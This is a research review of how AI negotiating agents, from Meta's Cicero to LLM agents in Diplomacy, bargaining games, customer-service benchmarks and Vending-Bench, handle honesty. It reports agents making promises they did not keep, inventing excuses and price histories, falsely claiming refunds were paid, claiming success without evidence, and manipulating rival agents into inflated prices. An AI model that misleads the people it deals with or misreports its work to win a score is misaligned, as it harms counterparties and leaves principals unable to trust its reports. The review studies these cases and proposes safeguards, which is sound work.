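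This filter can matter even if all eight messages to Italy are true, because it changes what Cicero discloses based on what the recipient will believe. Brown and colleagues write that, in their calculation, messages affect outcomes "only through beliefs". A path-specific objective that treated the recipient's beliefs as delicate would give no credit for this effect. In Diplomacy the credit is legitimate, since influencing Italy is part of the job. The same filter would be harmful if the manufacturer's purchasing agent applied it to its updates to the manufacturer, because it would tend to remove any update that mentioned the lawyers' objection.

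### Results against people

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. The games ended after a fixed number of turns, and each player's score was proportional to the square of the number of supply centres they held. Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second of the 19 who played at least five.

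These scores don't measure how much the messages contributed. Brown and colleagues compared the orders Cicero would have given at the start of each turn with those it gave after talking. The number of support orders between Cicero and another player that matched a real move rose from about 2.1 to 2.6 per game. Talking evidently helped Cicero coordinate, though it still coordinated less than the human players, who had 3.5 such orders per game.

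### The dispute over honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues write that basing messages on the orders Cicero really plans to play "maximizes Cicero's honesty". Mike Lewis, one of the designers, made a stronger claim in a public comment quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*. He wrote that Cicero never intentionally backstabs, because every message matches its current plan, but that the plan sometimes changes. The press simplified this further, as in Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not to Lie*.

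Adam Lerer, another of Cicero's designers, explained that they abandoned deception partly because Cicero was bad at judging how much a lie would hurt it later. In Diplomacy, a player who lies on one turn may need the same rival's help on the next. A purchasing agent that will never deal with a supplier again has less to lose by lying, so Cicero's success with mostly honest messages may not carry over to such an agent.

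In *AI Deception*, Park and colleagues searched the game transcripts and found several cases they consider deceptive. In the most serious one, Cicero, playing France, planned an invasion of the North Sea with Germany, then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind can't explain the promise, because Cicero had already made the plan with Germany.

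Strictly speaking, it could. *We need to talk about Cicero*, a later blog post, points out that Cicero may have revised its plan after every message, so each message matched its plan at the time. The post calls this reading absurd and prefers to judge Cicero by its effect on England. Another possibility is that Cicero made a conditional promise it had no plan to keep, and the promise still passed the consistency check. This could happen because an intent lists only orders for Cicero and the recipient, so it can't include a condition such as "if anyone invades" or an arrangement with Germany. The transcript alone doesn't show which explanation is right, but England would have been misled either way.

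Other cases involve agreements that were meant to last. As France, Cicero agreed with England to keep a zone free of troops, then soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. As Austria, it attacked Russia after a non-aggression agreement. The link between messages and plans is especially weak in these cases because Cicero plans only its orders for the current turn. The later orders in an intent come from a model that imitates people, so a promise of lasting peace reflects what a human player might intend rather than Cicero's own plan.

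After a technical fault took Cicero offline for ten minutes, it also told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. The language model tended to invent personal details because people in the training games often mention theirs. Brown and colleagues knew this and blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce it. The consistency check couldn't catch such a claim because intents contain only moves. The claim had little to do with the game, but it helped Cicero pass as human. The designers wanted to test whether it could, and they hadn't told opponents which games included an AI.

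*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, August 2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected AI behaviour, includes an account by Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero. He recalls that Cicero generally didn't lie about its plans, but when it planned something a player would dislike, it stopped writing to that player. On the next turn it quite often apologised, saying it hadn't seen the player's message in time and would otherwise have changed its orders. Players often accepted this and went on cooperating, while Cicero kept what it had gained.

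Zijlstra attributes the silence to the value filter, which he remembers as rejecting every candidate. In the supplement, however, that filter removes only three of eight candidates. The other filters may have removed the rest, since the nonsense filter by itself rejected 53% of messages in the league games. Zijlstra gives no counts and is recalling events from four years earlier, so we can't tell from his account how common the behaviour was. His account is still plausible. He suggests that Cicero picked up the excuse from human players, who often write something similar after a silence. A false statement about the past also doesn't contradict an intent, because an intent covers only present and future orders.

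In Diplomacy, it is normal to say nothing to a player you are about to attack. The excuse is plainly false, and the earlier silence made it believable.

### Measuring lies and persuasion

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to measure what the transcripts only illustrate. They ran 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. The human players knew they would face a computer. Before each round of talks, they entered their planned orders. They then marked each message they sent as true, neutral or a lie, and each one they received as true or a lie.

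To compare what players said with the orders they gave, the researchers had to extract moves from ordinary sentences. Annotators translated 8,878 utterances from earlier games into *abstract meaning representation*, a notation that records who does what to whom, and the researchers trained a program to do the same for new messages. They counted a commitment as broken when a player announced or accepted a move and then didn't make it. They counted persuasion when a player made a suggested move that they hadn't initially planned.

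| | Cicero to people | People to people |
|---|---|---|
| Messages the recipient marked as lies | 14.4% | 7.1% |
| Messages with a broken commitment | 0.76% | 1.5% |
| Suggestions that changed the recipient's orders | 10.9% | 21.1% |

People suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected one another, although it broke commitments half as often as people did. Their suspicions are poor evidence of lying, since they were right about only five of the 162 messages from other people that they marked as lies. But the count of broken commitments is also rough, because only about half of the cases that the program flagged were real, and it misses vague promises such as an offer of alliance. It would also miss silence and false excuses, so a low rate of broken commitments is compatible with what Zijlstra describes.

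Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if everyone had played equally well. It persuaded people about half as often as they persuaded one another, which suggests that it won mainly through tactics. The players knew they faced a computer, which may have made them harder to persuade.

The researchers also tested whether Cicero needs to communicate, using 180 games among copies of Cicero rather than games against people. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. The three either had full language, could send only messages about moves, or sent random messages from old games. Limiting communication did not impair Cicero's ability to win. The best condition, messages about moves only, added an estimated 0.2 supply centres (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8.

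This test probably understates the value of talking, because each copy that could talk had only two others to talk to. In the supplement, a version of Cicero that neither sent nor read messages averaged 10.5% against six normal copies, below the 14.3% expected from equal play. Still, Cicero's victories are weak evidence of its skill at persuasion or deception, because a clever attack can raise the end-state score just as a clever message can.

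### Detecting offers that are too good to be true

The same kind of forecast can help the person who receives a message. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses Cicero's value function, which estimates each player's future score, to look for deceptive proposals. Suppose Austria asks Italy to make a certain move and promises one in return. The method extracts both moves from the message and estimates how the scores would change if either player did something else. It computes three measures, shown here with invented scores.

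| Measure | What it compares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bait | Italy's score if both follow the proposal, minus its score if only Austria does | 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05 |
| Switch | Italy's score if both follow the proposal, minus its score if only Italy does | 0.20 − 0.08 = 0.12 |
| Edge | Austria's score if only Italy follows the proposal, minus its score if neither does | 0.22 − 0.14 = 0.08 |

Here the offer looks attractive to Italy, Italy would lose a lot if Austria broke its promise, and Austria would gain if the deception worked. A classifier uses the three numbers and the wording of the message to determine whether to flag it.

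The researchers tested the classifier on 1,000 messages from games between people, 80 of which the senders had marked as lies. It caught 19 of the lies and raised one false alarm, a precision of 95% and a recall of 24%. For comparison, they asked Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to judge the messages directly. It flagged 45.5% of them, and fewer than 10% of those were lies, hardly better than flagging at random. On a larger collection that included games with Cicero, the classifier's precision was 73%, based on human reviewers' comparisons of the promises in flagged messages with the orders that followed.

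Most of the lies it missed (41 of 61), such as false excuses and feigned loyalty, contained no explicit proposal, so there were no moves to compare. In the one false alarm, Germany could have gained by betraying Russia but kept its promise. The three measures show that a betrayal would benefit the sender, but not that the sender plans one.

Edge is close to what Cicero's value filter uses to rank messages, which is Cicero's expected score if the recipient responds as predicted and Cicero carries out its plan. When applied, the filter therefore tends to keep messages with a high Edge. A high Edge doesn't make a message deceptive, since a fair offer also benefits the sender. But the filter doesn't account for how much the recipient would lose, which Switch measures. A designer who wanted a fairer negotiator could calculate both Edge and Switch and block messages that score high on both.

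### What a link to current plans can guarantee

Even if it worked perfectly, tying messages to intents would only guarantee that a statement about Cicero's own orders this turn was true when Cicero sent it. In practice this is only likely, because the language model sometimes departs from the intent and the filter misses about a third of the contradictions. Cicero can also change its plan later without saying so, or not answer at all.

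It also leaves open which true things Cicero says. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes the writer Gwern, who argues that honesty is "a system-level property, not a part-level property". Cicero might sincerely propose that England move its fleet away from the coast, then calculate a turn later that the undefended coast is worth attacking. Its value function estimates the final score, so Cicero can favour proposals that create such openings without planning to use them. Nobody has shown how often this happened.

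One remedy is to make agreements binding. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* describes Diplomacy agents that negotiate joint plans as binding contracts. An agent then can't back out of what it agreed to when that suits it, but someone must enforce the contract, and agents can still withhold information.

Another is to require corrections. *We need to talk about Cicero* compares someone who backs out of sharing a flat and says so immediately with someone who keeps quiet for weeks. Both change their minds, but only the second leaves the other person relying on a false belief. Cicero already makes a new plan after every message, so a designer could have it check that plan against what it has told each player and send a correction where they differ. This would give away every surprise attack in Diplomacy, but the manufacturer would lose nothing it wants to keep. If its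 agent reports on Wednesday that it will offer faster payment and decides on Thursday not to, the agent should tell the manufacturer on Thursday. In case the agent stays silent, the manufacturer could ask every day whether the plan has changed and what the supplier still objects to, and treat a missing answer as a warning.

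## Language model agents in Diplomacy and bargaining games

Most language model agents lack Cicero's link between messages and planned moves, because the same general-purpose model writes the messages and chooses the moves. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents a test harness that lets such models play full games of Diplomacy without special training. The harness describes the board in words, including each unit's legal moves and nearest enemies, and the model replies with messages and orders.

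The model under test always played France, against six copies of Devstral-Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters. Players had three rounds of negotiation before each set of moves, and could write privately to anyone or publicly to everyone. The score adds the years a model survives, up to 1925, to the supply centres it holds at the end, with a bonus for winning early. It does not directly depend on whether the model's messages are true. OpenAI's o3 averaged 41.2 over 20 games, and the weakest model, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, averaged 29.4.

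### Counting broken promises

To measure reliability, Duffy and colleagues took eight games from each of four models and used two copies of GPT-4o as judges. One judge picked out France's promises and sorted them by type. Where it found several candidates, the researchers kept the one it was most confident about. The other compared that promise with France's next orders and counted it as broken if France violated it directly or indirectly, or failed to act.

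The average share of broken promises ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi K2. The share depended heavily on what the model had promised.

| Promise | Lowest share broken | Highest share broken |
|---|---|---|
| To stay neutral | 10.4% | 29.9% |
| To respect a defensive pact | 18.9% | 49.3% |
| To join an attack | 59.8% | 78.1% |
| To support another player's unit | 65.8% | 76.0% |

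Duffy and colleagues think the models keep promises that require little sacrifice and break those that would restrict them most. But incompetence would produce much the same pattern. A player can stay neutral by doing nothing, whereas supporting a unit takes a specific, correctly written order. The game engine rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders, and support orders were often invalid. So an agent that tried to help an ally but got the order wrong could be counted as having broken its promise.

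The judges are another weak point. Three of them agreed on 84% of 50 test messages, and their agreement score was 0.5 out of 1 after correcting for chance. But all three were GPT-4o with different randomness settings, so their agreement measures how consistent GPT-4o is rather than how accurate. If GPT-4o tends to mistake suggestions for promises, all three copies probably do. The rates also can't be compared with Cicero's 0.76%, which was a share of all messages rather than of promises.

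Exchanging messages seems to have changed how well some models played. Without messages, o3 beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points, but with messages it led by only 0.65 points, a gap that chance could easily explain. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations with other players made it reluctant to take their territory. If so, promises can lower an agent's score even when nobody enforces them.

In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label messages from human games for eight tactics, such as discussing moves, giving reasons, building rapport and apologising. Players who used any of these tactics tended to gain more supply centres that year, with correlations from 0.13 for sharing personal thoughts to 0.24 for discussing moves. A player with more allies also has more to talk about, so these correlations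 don't show that the tactics worked. When language models were given situations from the same games, they used a different mix of tactics from people, and training on human messages brought them closer.

None of the eight tactics concerns honesty. Describing a real plan and describing a false one both count as discussing a move, and an invented excuse would count as an apology. So a developer who trains an agent to negotiate like successful people may also teach it to lie as they do, unless someone filters out the lies, as Cicero's designers tried to do.

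### Telling a lie from a change of plan

Even if the judges make no mistakes, a broken promise is weak evidence of a lie. France may sincerely promise to support Italy, then hear from Germany that Italy is about to attack, and change its orders. Or it may promise support it doesn't intend to give, then decide to give it, so the lie counts as a kept promise. To separate these cases, researchers need to know what the agent planned when it sent the message.

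In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded this in six simple games, each played by groups of five agents for ten rounds. In each round, an agent first privately writes down what it plans to do and what it will say. It then makes a non-binding public announcement. After seeing everyone's announcements, it chooses an action, and only the actions determine the payoffs. If the agent plans one thing, announces another and then follows its plan, the researchers call the broken announcement premeditated. If it announces its real plan and then does something else, they call the deviation impulsive.

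In the Diner's Dilemma, five players split a restaurant bill, so each gains by ordering the expensive meal. GPT-5.2 broke its announcements 96.7% of the time, and it had planned to in more than 96% of those cases. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where someone must bear a cost or everyone loses, it had planned only 4.5% of its broken announcements in advance. It mostly changed its choice after hearing from the other players. Simply counting broken announcements would classify these changes as deceit too.

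A planned false announcement can also be harmless. Llama 4 Maverick broke 98.4% of its announcements in the Diner's Dilemma by announcing the expensive meal and then ordering the cheap one. Its groups earned an average of 2.99 per player per round, compared with 2.00 for GPT-5.2's groups, whose members all ordered the expensive meal.

The private plans are also text that the model writes, and Shi and colleagues warn that they may not reflect how it decides. The prompts may also have raised the premeditation rate, because they had the agent state its planned action and its planned announcement separately, which implies that the two could differ, and reminded it of its plan just before it acted.

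Accidents can also make an honest message look false. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had models play rival leaders in simulated nuclear crises. Each turn, a model publicly signalled what it would do and privately chose an action, which the simulation occasionally replaced with a more aggressive one. On the last turn of one game, GPT-5.2 signalled an expanded nuclear campaign, at 725 on a scale that ends at 1,000, and chose exactly that. An accident then changed the action to all-out nuclear war, at 1,000, so its rival saw an action far more aggressive than the signal. Similarly, a purchasing agent that promises to pay a supplier may look dishonest if its bank rejects the payment.

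Some designs don't need a record of the agent's plans. *Age of LLM* (2026) uses a strategy game and compares each message with what its sender did in the same half-turn, which leaves the sender little time to change its plans. *BazaarBench* (2026) simulates a second-hand market and checks, among other things, whether sellers promise one item to two buyers. A seller can't keep both promises, so it shouldn't have made the second, although it may have forgotten the first.

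### Free messages and their effects

Economists use the term *cheap talk* for non-binding messages that don't directly reduce the sender's payoff. Such messages could help players cooperate, or help one player exploit another. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, tested this with four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They paired each model with a copy of itself for ten rounds of one of four games, under one of six framings such as business or international relations. In half of the 19,200 pairs, the players exchanged one-sentence messages before every round.

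One of the games was the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing.

| Result of a round | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 42.2% | 72.3% |
| One exploits the other | 32.7% | 19.5% |
| Both defect | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Messages raised cooperation and reduced exploitation. They cut a cooperating player's chance of meeting a defector from 28% to 12%. In the other three games, joint cooperation also became more common and one-sided results less common.

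However, much of the improvement came from agents no longer switching between cooperating and defecting after every round. Without messages, 80% of the Qwen agents and 86% of the Granite agents did this in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With messages, Qwen's cooperation rate rose from 44% to 91%, whereas Falcon and Gemma, which had switched less often, gained only 9 and 11 percentage points. In a separate test, even irrelevant sentences such as "The sky is blue" made Qwen less likely to switch, so the messages may have helped more by making the models' choices steadier than by building trust. Lorè and colleagues measured actions and payoffs, but not whether players did what they had said they would do.

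Messages may do more harm when the players are different models. Shi and colleagues put one Llama agent in the Diner's Dilemma with four Claude agents. Llama tended to order the cheap meal when the others said they would, and the others then ordered the expensive one. Llama earned 0.02 per round, while the others earned 2.62. A developer who tests an agent only against copies of itself would miss this problem.

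In the game *Among Us*, lying is part of the impostors' role. They secretly kill crewmates, who try to finish their tasks and identify the impostors. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 text-only games, each with four to eight copies of Llama 3.2. Players could speak only at meetings, which ended in a vote on whom to eject, and games were scored only by which side won. Of the statements Gemini classified as deceptive, 91.2% were equivocation, meaning vague or hedged remarks, and only 2.2% were outright falsehoods.

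None of the types of deception reliably predicted who won. The number of impostors and the number of ejections mattered much more. But this is weak evidence that lying doesn't help, because there were so few outright lies. Equivocation was the most common label for crewmates as well as impostors, and crewmates had no killings to hide, so the label probably covers a lot of ordinary vagueness. Concealment, at 0.7%, is hard to spot because the statement leaves out the important fact.

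Outcomes can be a poor guide to honesty even when the messages are clear. In *Four Bridges* (2026), only one agent knows which room is deadly. At least one uninformed agent entered that room in 94% of runs. Unless the informed agent disclosed the danger, the rate was similar whether it had been deceptive or honest. An end-state score would therefore barely distinguish an agent that lured others into the room from one that tried to steer them away without explaining why.

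### Training agents to win customers and votes

The models in these games did not train on their scores, so the studies can't show whether rewarding success makes false statements more common. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested this with two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between two versions of each message. One training method taught the model to imitate the winning version, and the other also taught it to predict the audience's comments.

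The models had instructions to be truthful, but the audience saw only their messages and could not check them against the source. GPT-4o then compared each message with the original product description, biography or article and flagged misrepresentation or disinformation.

| Messages flagged as false or misleading | Before training | After imitating winners | After also predicting comments |
|---|---|---|---|
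| Sales, Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

The rates rose in five of the six rows, but some of the large relative increases are small in absolute terms. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by 57%, or about five more pitches out of 1,024. The paper's headline result for sales, a 6.3% increase with 14% more deceptive marketing, also combines figures from two different training methods. The method that gave Llama the 6.3-point gain raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%.

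The link between winning and lying also varies by model and task. Imitating winners changed Qwen's success in sales by only 0.08 points, so its extra false claims did little to help it sell. Llama won more attention on social media while spreading less disinformation. The clearest evidence for a link comes from Qwen on social media, where training on the audience's choices and comments raised its win rate by 7.5 points and nearly tripled its disinformation. Since El and Zou compare trained models with untrained ones, some of the increase may come from fine-tuning itself. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages would help separate that effect from the effect of learning what wins.

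People also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, so the training didn't merely exploit quirks of the simulated customers.

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulates a market in which sellers know an item's true quality and buyers, like real customers, find out only after paying. Researchers can then compare advertised quality with true quality under different market rules, without asking a judge to guess what the seller knew. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) uses a model to judge honesty in bargaining, but gives that model both sides' private information.

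The agents in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) traded real belongings. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then bargained for a week on the company's messaging system. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also varied the model in parallel runs whose deals nobody carried out. The stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less, against a median price of $12. People rated both models' deals as equally fair, so a principal may not notice when its agent bargains badly.

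Anthropic reported prices and satisfaction but not how often the agents said false things. At least one did, telling another agent that it had been busy moving into a new home. Anyone counting false statements would have to decide whether to include one by an agent whose owner had asked it to talk like a cowboy down on his luck. While haggling over a folding bike, that agent said its boots had holes in them. This was false and may have been meant to win sympathy, but it fit the style its owner requested, and probably nobody believed it.

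### Asking the negotiator for a forecast

The employees in Project Deal couldn't question their agents during the bargaining. Most users would probably want to question theirs, and an agent that negotiates well may give them misleading answers without breaking the game's rules.

Suppose an agent is playing France in Diplomacy, and its user asks whether England will attack the port of Brest this turn. The agent is about to offer England help in taking Belgium. The offer is a bluff, which the game allows. The agent thinks England has a 20% chance of attacking Brest if it receives the offer and a 60% chance if it doesn't. Since the agent plans to send the offer, it answers 20%.

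The user concludes that England is friendly, so she tells the agent to ignore it and spend the turn negotiating with Germany. The agent obeys, and without its planned bluff, the chance of an attack rises to 60%. The agent's forecast was honest and the bluff was legitimate, but the user took the 20% as a fact about England when it described how England would respond to the bluff.

Averaging over the agent's possible plans wouldn't help. If the agent is 75% likely to send the offer, the overall chance of an attack is 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 60% = 30%. A 30% forecast could be perfectly calibrated over many games, but it would be wrong for each turn, because the chance is 20% if the agent sends the offer and 60% if it doesn't.

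The agent should instead say that the chance is 20% if it sends the offer and 60% if it doesn't. If the user intends to keep the plan, she can use the 20%. If she is thinking of dropping the offer, she can see that the chance would rise to 60%. The agent should also tell her that the offer is a bluff, because England will be less trusting next turn when no help arrives in Belgium. If the question comes from someone who mustn't know the plan, such as an ally, the agent can at least say that its forecast depends on messages it hasn't sent yet.

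Payne's crisis game mostly avoids this problem. Each model forecasts its rival's next action before choosing its own signal and action. Both sides choose independently, so a model can't use that turn's signal to make its forecast come true. In games without a deadline, Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts were off by an average of 85 points on a scale from −95 to 1,000. In Diplomacy, players exchange messages before submitting orders, so a model that makes a forecast during the talks has to account for what it will say next.

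Conditional forecasts are harder to score, because if the agent sends the offer, nobody learns whether its 60% forecast for not sending it was right. In practice games, a developer could randomly withhold some planned messages and score whichever forecast applied. The agent would lose some good positions, but the developer would also learn how much the agent's messages change what rivals do.

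## Agent task records and prediction markets: cases observed outside experiments

In a practice game, a developer can withhold some of an agent's messages and see what changes. In most other tasks, the developer has only the final result and a record of the agent's steps. Several benchmarks from 2026 grade the result and the steps separately, which shows how often agents reach a correct result in a faulty way.

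### Correct results with missing steps

*CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested customer-service agents in six regulated areas, including banking, insurance and healthcare. Suppose a customer tells her bank about a wrong transaction, and the bank wants her to confirm the complaint in writing. A US rule called Regulation E requires the bank to tell her this and give her the address to write to. One agent does so and files the dispute. Another files an identical dispute but never mentions the confirmation. Both get the same end-state score, but the second customer doesn't know she still has to confirm her complaint in writing.

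CXBench therefore gives each run two verdicts. The outcome check compares the final business records with what the customer wanted. The process check applies fixed rules, such as requiring the customer to confirm a draft before it is submitted. A language model also reads the conversation for problems like misleading promises. Seven models each attempted 120 tasks with a simulated customer.

| Verdict | Runs | Share |
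|---|---|---|
| Correct outcome, process passed | 116 | 13.8% |
| Correct outcome, process failed | 466 | 55.5% |
| Wrong outcome | 258 | 30.7% |

So four out of five runs with correct outcomes had a process failure. In banking, 94.3% of runs ended with the right records, but only 5.7% passed both checks. Checking the process also shows differences between models with the same outcome score. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash both reached the right outcome 77.5% of the time, but GLM-5.1 passed both checks in 21.7% of runs and DeepSeek in 13.3%.

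These rates look alarming partly because a run fails the process check if it misses a single requirement, however minor. An agent that met each of six requirements 75% of the time, independently, would meet all six only 18% of the time. The rates also depend on which requirements are included. When GPT-5.4 could submit cases itself instead of leaving submission to the software, its rate of passing both checks fell from 20.8% to 0.8%. After the researchers removed the checks that concerned only the method of submission, the rate was 18.3%.

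The judge model is probably a smaller problem. Of 120 runs that an expert also reviewed, the judge marked 87 as failures and the expert marked 93, with 83 marked by both. If anything, the judge was slightly lenient, although the researchers had used the same runs to refine it. Yu and colleagues also note that a failed check doesn't establish a breach of the law.

CXBench provides no evidence that the agents skipped steps to score better, and most of the failures could be carelessness. But the failures do show that a developer who trained on the outcome check alone would reward the careless runs as much as the compliant ones.

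### Sound steps without the result

The two verdicts can also differ in the opposite direction. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that grades agents as they use websites. Its process score measures how well the agent carried out each part of the task, without penalising it for obstacles such as a login wall or a sold-out product. Its outcome verdict is whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The researchers applied the system to GPT-5 and the small model Fara-7B on three sets of web tasks.

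| Tasks and agent | Process success | Outcome success | Success by the benchmark's own checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, Fara-7B | 49.0% | 37.9% | 74.6% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5 | 79.4% | 71.0% | 90.6% |
| Online-Mind2Web, Fara-7B | 25.8% | 15.8% | 32.2% |
| Online-Mind2Web, GPT-5 | 64.9% | 48.6% | 62.0% |
| WebTailBench, Fara-7B | 39.6% | 23.2% | 39.6% |
| WebTailBench, GPT-5 | 63.5% | 39.9% | 62.5% |

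Process success is 8 to 24 points higher than outcome success, whereas in CXBench fewer runs passed on process than on outcome. Different definitions explain most of this contrast. CXBench measures whether the agent did everything the rules required, while Rosset and colleagues judge whether it did well in the circumstances. They also fail the outcome if the agent bought something unrequested, such as a warranty, which a check for the requested product alone would miss. Disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in these gaps, so the process and outcome verdicts may differ on more runs than the table suggests. Some of the gap may also come from grading error, since the system missed 32% of the successful outcomes and 24% of the successful processes on one set of human-labelled runs.

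The last column is relevant to agents that say they have finished when they haven't. WebVoyager's checker reads the agent's final answer alongside its screenshots, and it passed 45% of the runs that human labellers considered failures in one dataset and 60% in another. Rosset and colleagues' system passed 1% and 8%. It treats "claiming success without evidence" as the agent's own fault, trusts screenshots over what the agent says, and looks for the most relevant screenshots for each requirement. A newer model alone gave WebVoyager's checker much of the same improvement on the first dataset, cutting its rate from 45% to 10%, though it then missed 44% of the real successes.

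People miss these failures as well. When outside annotators saw the system's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their outcome judgements, nearly all from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues attribute the changes to failures the annotators had overlooked, though some annotators may have deferred to a confident explanation.

### How much a process score adds

Checking every step costs money, and a developer already knows the final status of a task and what it cost to run. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, asked whether a process score adds information beyond these. Their agents wrote tests for 158 known bugs in Python software. A good test fails while the bug is present and passes once someone fixes it. Like a developer who doesn't yet have the fix, the agents could see only whether a test failed with the bug present. The researchers then ran each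 test against the real fix, repeated the run, and checked that the test still failed after an unrelated change to the software.

Of 1,255 attempts, 722 produced a test that ran and failed, as it should. Only 208 of these passed the hidden checks, so 71% of the tests that looked right were useless. This is the same blind spot as in CXBench, but here the researchers found it by running code, without a judge.

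Five versions of the open model Qwen3 then read the records and scored the quality of the work. Final status and cost alone predicted which tests were good with an AUROC of about 0.83. Adding scores from the versions with 4 to 14 billion parameters raised this by 0.014 to 0.023, gains indistinguishable from zero. Adding scores from the 32-billion-parameter version raised it by 0.050 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.095). Simple counts, such as how many files the agent read and how often it ran its own test, could provide most of that gain. Once the prediction included those counts, the 32-billion-parameter version's scores added only 0.020, with an interval that just includes zero.

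CXBench still has reason to include its second verdict, because the bank must tell the customer about written confirmation whether or not the omission predicts anything else. Yan and colleagues also found that a process score helps most when the final status is least informative. Among the 722 tests that looked right, 42.0% of those with above-median process scores were good, compared with 17.2% of the rest.

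When Yan and colleagues told the large judge the result of the visible check, the AUROC of its score alone rose from 0.728 to 0.831, so a process score from a judge that knows the result partly duplicates that result. Hiding all the tool outputs, which left only the agent's own account, made no clear difference. The researchers warn that the judge may be relying on that account, which would make it a poor safeguard against an agent that misreports its work. The study covers one kind of task, and 91% of the good tests came from two software projects.

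### Agents told to maximise a bank balance

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents on long tasks, publishes some of the most detailed records of agents misleading the people they deal with. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model gets $500 and runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, bargains with them by email, sets prices and answers complaints. Its instructions state that it will be "judged solely on" its bank account balance. Some suppliers overcharge or try a bait-and-switch, so hard bargaining is part of the task.

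Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models lied to suppliers. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier had refused to lower the price to $1.00. The model told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. The lie is nearly identical to the invented rival bid in the contract example, and the saving directly increased the final balance.

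In another run, Opus 5.5 gave a new supplier a false list of past prices. It had been paying about 1.2 times what it considered a benchmark price and wanted to pay about 0.95 times that benchmark. It multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told the supplier that its previous distributor had charged the resulting prices "for months", though it had dealt with that distributor for about three weeks. The model did not alter its accounts, so checking them would not have revealed the false prices.

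Models also recall prices incorrectly, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This test is fairly demanding and probably misses some lies.

According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, three earlier Claude models, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, all lied about paying refunds. An unpaid refund leaves the balance higher by the full amount, and the score includes no penalty for leaving the customer waiting. The website Claude World quotes Opus 4.6's review of its year, which listed "Refund Avoidance" as a strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars. A manager may have the authority to refuse a doubtful claim, but telling a customer that the money is on its way when it isn't is a false report.

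Readers disagree about whether the instructions permitted any of this. Some think a model told to care only about its balance did what it was told, much like a player bluffing in Diplomacy. Andon Labs considers asking for a low price normal negotiation, but not inventing a price history. That distinction seems right for a purchasing agent, as in the contract example. But the instructions make the balance the only measure of performance, so the benchmark is better evidence of how models act under a badly specified goal than of how they act when told to be honest.

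The models themselves draw the line between competition and misconduct in odd places. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a version in which several models ran vending machines side by side. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50, then cut its own price to $2.14. Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus told Sol that it considered the trick competitive rather than fraudulent, so it wouldn't report it to management. When Opus matched the lower price, Sol asked management to punish Opus. Management answered every complaint with the same noncommittal message and never intervened.

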